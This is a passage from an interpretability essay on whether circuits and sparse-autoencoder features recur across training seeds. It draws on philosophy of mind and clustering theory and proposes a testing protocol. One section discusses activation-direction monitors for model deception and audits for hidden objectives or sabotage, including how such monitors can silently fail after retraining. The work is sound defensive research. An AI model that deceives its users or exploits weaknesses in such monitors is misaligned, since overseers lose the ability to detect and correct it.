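Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s about whether a general description can be true of systems with nothing physical in common. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, considers the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If the theory is true, mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be in that state whenever they are in pain. The same theory about hunger fails if a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry while their brains are in different kinds of state, and Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly likely that such cases exist.

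He proposes instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to the creature's inputs, behaviour and other states. Many physical arrangements could have those relations. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Weak universality applies the same idea to retrained networks.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the point to whole sciences. His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People have paid one another with wampum, dollar bills and cheques. A physical description that covered all of these would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". Fodor argues that whether the items have anything physical in common is irrelevant to whether the law is true, how interesting it is or how well the evidence supports it.

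When circuits vary between training seeds, that counts against a general claim about circuits but not necessarily against a more abstract claim about subtasks. A comparison must be made at the same level of detail as the claim it tests, and the table above needs to be read accordingly.

Restating a claim at a higher level does not always make it a good explanation. "Two detectors or a template" would be true of a mixed set of networks, but it only lists findings. Fodor requires a law to cover possible cases as well as actual ones. A reasonable equivalent for a claim about networks is that it should predict something about networks nobody has examined, such as which deletions will be selective or which unfamiliar images will cause mistakes.

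How much realisations vary is also an empirical question. Putnam concedes that octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eye structures from different kinds of cells, and that evolution might have done the same with pain, though he considers that hypothesis ambitious. Researchers who study networks are better placed than he was, because they can repeat training and count how often the same structure appears.

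Multiple realisability can explain why two networks might differ internally, but not why two analyses of the same network disagree. If two anatomists dissect the same octopus and report different organs, at least one of them has probably missed something, and the same applies to two conflicting analyses of one network.

A less famous passage in Putnam's paper does bear on that case. He observes that one physical system can realise many abstract machines at once, so it has a functional organisation only relative to a particular description. He also remarks that everything is a machine of the relevant kind "under some Description", and for that reason he calls one condition of his own theory empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues later proved something close to this for neural networks, showing that a flexible enough map can align almost any algorithm with any network that does the same task.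 The number of descriptions that fit a single network is therefore no reason to be a pluralist and accept them all. An analyst has to restrict which descriptions count and defend the restriction.

### What instability costs a safety team

Some safety work relies directly on the parts researchers find inside models. A monitor might track one direction in a model's activations and raise an alarm when the model seems to be deceiving its user. Auditors might inspect a model's features or circuits and conclude that it has no hidden objective. Both the monitor and the audit apply to a particular model, and developers keep replacing their models.

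Bali and colleagues warn that circuits found in a single training run risk being "stochastic artifacts", and they call robustness across runs a prerequisite for overseeing AI systems at scale. That requirement is too strong for a monitor on a single deployed model. The monitor works if the direction it reads reliably tracks deception in that model, even if a retrained copy would have used a different direction. The warning matters more for the next model, because a team that found the right direction once can't assume it will find the same one again.

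A retrained model need not use the same axes, so the direction a monitor watched in the old model may be meaningless in the new one. The team has to find a new direction, set a new alarm threshold and measure again how often the monitor misses. It can keep the search procedure, the test cases and the standard the monitor must meet. The residual stream's stability across seeds suggests that the information a monitor needs may well be in the new model too, but it doesn't show which direction to watch.

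The testing alone can be demanding. By the same formula as before, a monitor that catches all n deceptive responses in a test could have a miss rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95 percent confidence. To show that it misses no more than 5 percent, the team needs about 59 examples with no misses. The examples must be independent, come from the new model, and resemble the deception the team is worried about. They may be hard to collect if the new model rarely deceives anyone or does so in new ways.

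Smaller changes can also require a new test. Some attention heads in Pythia models changed function during training while performance stayed steady, so a monitor that relies on one of them could stop working with no visible change in the model's behaviour. Xin's results imply that retraining a mixture-of-experts model from the same data and seed carries a similar risk.

Instability is a bigger problem for an audit than for a monitor, because a monitor needs only one part that works, while an audit often depends on not finding something. An auditor who reports that a model has no feature for sabotage assumes the list of features is complete, and a second analysis of the same model may well find features the first one missed. The auditor can still report which behaviours and interventions the team tested and what happened, because those results don't depend on the list.

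## Can decompositions be made more stable, and does that make them more accurate?

A safety team could reuse more of its work if every analysis returned the same parts. Changing how the network is trained is one way to achieve this, and training with AdamW may have made attention heads more consistent across runs. Most researchers who want more agreement change the method of analysis instead. Several of their methods increase agreement between runs, but there is less evidence that they find parts closer to the ones the network uses.

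### The case for aiming at agreement

Song and colleagues want researchers to report agreement between SAEs as routinely as reconstruction error, mostly for practical reasons. Interpreting thousands of features takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse that work only if the next dictionary contains the same features. When someone trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the features, outsiders can't check them against the data, so recurrence across runs is one of the few reasons to trust them.

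They also think pessimism about SAEs has gone too far. On one layer of Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features reached a one-to-one score of 0.80 across three analysis seeds. This is closer to a best case than a typical one, because they tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement. The average also hides large differences between rare and common features:

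| Times active per million tokens | Features | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

An auditor looking for a rare behaviour would therefore depend on the least reproducible features.

Song and colleagues support their optimism with a theorem about sparse descriptions. If every activation is a sum of at most k features, and no two different sums of this kind give the same activation, then with enough varied examples only one dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly, up to renaming and rescaling its features. TopK SAEs suit this theorem because they keep k feature strengths for each input. But real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, and the theorem doesn't show that training will find the unique dictionary when there is one.

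### Estimating strengths one input at a time

Choi and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement comes from the encoder. A standard SAE calculates its feature strengths in a single pass, which is fast but inexact, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit the inexact strengths. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. It repeats three steps:

1. For each activation h, it searches for the non-negative strengths z that minimise ½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, leaving out a constant offset.
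2. It keeps the features with non-zero strengths and re-estimates those strengths without the λ term, which makes them all too small.
3. It holds the strengths fixed and updates the dictionary, with a penalty on features that are active together and point in similar directions.

The penalty prevents the near-copies that inflated agreement in one variant of the method.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on two image models and two small language models, with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. Across seeds, matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between their directions and an average correlation of 0.78 between their activities. These scores are 18 and 36 percent above the averages for six other types of SAE, but only 2 and 13 percent above the best competitor on each measure. ConSDL therefore improves agreement about when features are active much more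 than agreement about their directions.

For the largest dictionaries, training took about ten times as long as for TopK, not counting the time to run the model under study. Calculating strengths for new inputs took more than 20 times as long. In the same training time, an analyst could train about ten TopK dictionaries and keep the features that recur.

The more stable features were not clearly more informative. Choi and colleagues tested how well a few features from each dictionary could identify known categories, such as the class of an image. With one feature, ConSDL did about as well as the best competing method, and with five it did slightly worse on all four models.

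### Anchoring features to real activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where features can point. Each feature must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. A relaxed version allows each feature to move a short distance away from its average:

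D = WC + Λ

Each row of D is a feature, each row of C is a cluster centre, W contains the weights, and Λ contains the small adjustments.

They compared methods on the image model DINOv2, using 2,000 features and four seeds. In a separate test, they made images that each combined four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 kinds. They trained a dictionary with one feature per kind, then measured how accurately the best feature for each kind indicated whether an object of that kind was present.

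| Method | Agreement between seeds | Variance explained | Accuracy on planted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.71 | 84% | 0.80 |
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89% | 0.94 |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55% | 0.76 |

The archetypal SAE improves both agreement and accuracy here. Convex NMF, an older method that also builds its features from averages of the data, is just as stable but does worst on the other two measures. Its accuracy of 0.76 is not far above what a feature that is never active would score. Such a feature is right whenever an object is absent, which would be about 71 percent of the time if the sets were spread evenly between 9 and 20 kinds of object.

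The archetypal SAE's agreement across runs may be partly built in. The published pseudocode starts each feature at the cluster centre with the same index, so runs that share centres begin with identical dictionaries. *Ablating Archetypes*, by Brzozowski and Chung, identified this problem. The features are also crowded together. Measured by stable rank, about six directions dominate the archetypal dictionary, compared with about 140 for TopK. Crowded features match well even by chance, and Fel and colleagues' comparison has no chance baseline. Choi and colleagues tried to include the method in their comparison but couldn't get it to train reliably.

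### Circuits with a guarantee

For circuits, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. Their method can be added to any circuit search whose result doesn't depend on the order of the examples:

1. Make 1,000 smaller datasets by deleting each example from the original with probability p.
2. Run the search on each one, and record how often it includes each component.
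3. Certify a component as "in" if it is included with probability above τ, and as "out" if it is left out with probability above τ. Otherwise, leave it undecided and exclude it from the circuit.

An edit means adding, removing or replacing one example. The theorem states that, with at least 99.9 percent confidence, a certified component keeps its status for every dataset within r edits of the original, where

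r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. In the image experiments, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, so r is 1.

The formula holds because an example that differs between two datasets is deleted 60 percent of the time, and the search then receives the same data either way. Editing one example can therefore change a component's probability of inclusion by at most 0.4. A component that starts above 0.95 stays above 0.55, so most searches still include it. Two edits could change the probability by as much as 0.64, and most searches might then leave the component out.

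This argument supports a slightly weaker guarantee than the theorem states. A component whose probability falls from 0.951 to 0.94 keeps its majority but changes from "in" to "undecided".

One edit is also a small change compared with Méloux and colleagues' resampling with replacement, which would have left about 37 percent of the original examples out of each new dataset on average. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits, but with τ at 0.95 this requires deleting 99 percent of the examples each time, which is practical only with a large dataset. The guarantees don't cover changes in the search settings or the training seed at any value of r.

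The certified circuits were smaller and often more accurate. On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits for a ResNet-101 recognised 95 percent of images of their own class, compared with 83 percent for the uncertified circuits, which were about twice as large. In GPT-2 small, both kinds of circuit reached 100 percent on three tasks, but the certified ones had 38 to 75 percent fewer edges. Certification took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search, because the 1,000 searches can share most of their calculations.

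However, this kind of accuracy is poor evidence of faithfulness. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the full network was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits 94 percent. A faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes, but these circuits must disagree with the network on at least 87 percent of the images. The test also gave each circuit only images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 percent on crocodiles.

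### A constant answer is perfectly stable

An analysis method could have the same fault as that crocodile circuit. A method that ignored the network and always returned the same list of parts would score perfectly on every measure of agreement. Certification would leave none of its components undecided, even though the list would explain nothing about the network.

This problem also arises in clustering, which sorts data into groups. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál point out in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006) that any algorithm that always gives the same output is stable under their definition. A decomposition method can come close to this unintentionally. A fixed starting dictionary, a tight restriction on the features or a very small number of parts can each increase agreement between runs because less of the result depends on the network.

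### Stable clusters, wrong number

Clustering also shows how a method that does use the data can be stable and wrong. The common method k-means searches for the k centres that minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre, and groups together the points that share a centre. The analyst has to choose k, and a popular way is to cluster many samples of the data and pick the k that gives the most consistent result. Song and colleagues suggest similarly using agreement to choose how many features may be active at once in an SAE.

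Suppose the data form three equally large, tight groups at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and the analyst asks for two clusters. Combining the groups at 0 and 1 gives an average squared distance from points to their cluster centers of about 0.17, while combining those at 1 and 10 gives 13.5. With enough data, the best division always combines the groups at 0 and 1, so the result is stable even though there are three groups.

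If the groups are at 0, 5 and 10 instead, the two divisions are equally good, and chance differences between samples determine the result. Two is the wrong number of clusters in both cases, but the clustering is unstable only when the data are symmetrical.

Ben-David and colleagues proved more generally that if one division is uniquely best by the algorithm's own criterion, an algorithm that finds it becomes perfectly stable as the sample grows. For example, points spread evenly along a line have no clusters, yet k-means divides them stably for every k.

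Stability is more useful in practice than the theorem suggests, as von Luxburg (2010) explains in *Clustering stability*. The theorem assumes an algorithm that always finds the best division, but k-means starts from random centres and can settle on a worse one. If k is too large, different starts split different groups, so the results disagree. If k is right and the starting centres are well chosen, the results tend to agree. If k is too small, the results may agree or disagree.

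Instability can therefore be a sign that a decomposition has too many parts, but a decomposition with too few can still be stable. A method that looks for two parts in a network with three subtasks might combine the same two subtasks every time. Likewise, the high agreement of the 15-feature dictionary of reasoning steps doesn't show that there are 15 types of step.

Even the warning about too many parts may not carry over to SAEs. Von Luxburg expects it to work for about ten clusters, not a hundred, and the proofs cover only very simple data. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) also showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, stability measured on a finite sample can't be guaranteed to reflect the true stability.

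### Tests to run alongside stability

Three further tests can detect a method that is stable for the wrong reasons.

An analyst can test a decomposition by predicting what removing each part will do, then removing it while the network processes inputs that weren't used to find the part. The analyst should compare the predictions with the network's own outputs, including its mistakes, and compare the effect of each removal with the effect of removing other parts of the same size. A method that always returned the same list of parts would fail this test unless the list happened to fit the network.

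One check is to repeat the whole procedure on untrained networks with random weights. A method that always returns the same decomposition agrees with itself just as well on these as on trained networks. If a real method also agrees equally well on both, its agreement comes from the method or the data, not from anything the network learned. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability methods are prone to "dead salmon" artefacts, named after a brain-scanning study in which uncorrected statistics showed activity in a dead fish.

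An analyst can test a decomposition method by planting known parts and checking whether the method recovers them. For example, one could train an "inside" detector and an "in contact" detector separately, join them into one network, and apply the method to that network. Most published tests instead plant features in artificial activations.

These tests show that decompositions can be accurate without agreeing closely across runs. In one experiment, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data generated from 80 planted features. The SAEs scored 0.95 for recovering the planted features but only 0.77 for agreeing with each other. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because recovery counts only the best 80 matches while agreement counts all 160. The spare features also let different runs represent the same planted feature in different ways.

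In Choi and colleagues' 16 synthetic settings, stability and accuracy usually went together. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the planted directions and 0.99 with recovery of their strengths. This supports using agreement as a rough guide when comparing similar methods, though a method that always returned the same output would agree perfectly across seeds whether or not it was accurate. ConSDL recovered the planted features almost perfectly in every setting, but agreement between its seeds was lower on real models. Choi and colleagues based both their method and their synthetic data on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, and they suggest that this may not hold for real activations.

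### A protocol

A study of one kind of network could combine these tests as follows.

1. Train twelve networks, changing only the training seed. Use two to choose settings, and leave them out of the results.
2. Analyse each of the other ten with five analysis seeds, following the nested design.
3. On two of the ten, repeat the analysis with ten resampled datasets, and then with ten other reasonable choices of settings.
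4. Fix the matching rule and threshold before the main runs. Within a network, match features one-to-one, and require the cosine between their directions times the cosine between their activity to be at least 0.875. For features of equal strength, this keeps Karl Li's layer error at or below 0.25. Between networks, match by correlation of activity on shared inputs, with a threshold chosen on the two pilot networks.
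5. Measure chance agreement by analysing two networks with random weights five times each, and by shuffling the inputs between real networks before matching.
6. For each part, report how many analyses and how many networks it appears in, how often it is active, and what happens on new inputs when it is removed. Give the averages as well.
7. Limit claims about a network's own parts to those that recur when the analysis is repeated, and claims about a kind of network to those that also recur across training seeds.

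These numbers support only modest claims. At 95 percent confidence, a part that appears in nine of the ten networks could be present in as few as 61 percent of such networks. At the same confidence level, a part that appears in all four other analyses of a network could have as little as a 47 percent chance of appearing in the next. If a conclusion depends on one part, the analyst should run more analyses of that network.

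The protocol requires twelve training runs and about 120 analyses, including 20 for the pilots. If an analysis takes a tenth as much compute as a training run, the total is equivalent to 24 training runs. A study with one network and one analysis takes the equivalent of 1.1, so the protocol needs about 22 times as much compute. That is feasible for small models but not for the largest ones.

### When there is only one large model

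If retraining is too expensive, the analyst can still vary the seed, data and settings of the analysis. The analyst can also run random-weight controls, which need no training, and interventions on new inputs, which need only access to the model. Together these checks can support claims about that model's parts, but not about what another training run would produce.

Other versions of the model are poor substitutes for independent runs, because checkpoints from one training run share a history and fine-tuned copies start from the same weights. An analyst might instead resume training from an early checkpoint with the data in a new order. Branching from a later checkpoint takes less compute but can greatly understate the variation, as Xin's late changes of layout showed.

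An analyst can train smaller models of the same design with several seeds and check whether the method finds parts that recur across them. If it doesn't, the analyst has no basis for assuming that the large model's parts would recur. Even if it does, the large model could behave differently, so the analyst should state the tested model sizes when making the claim.
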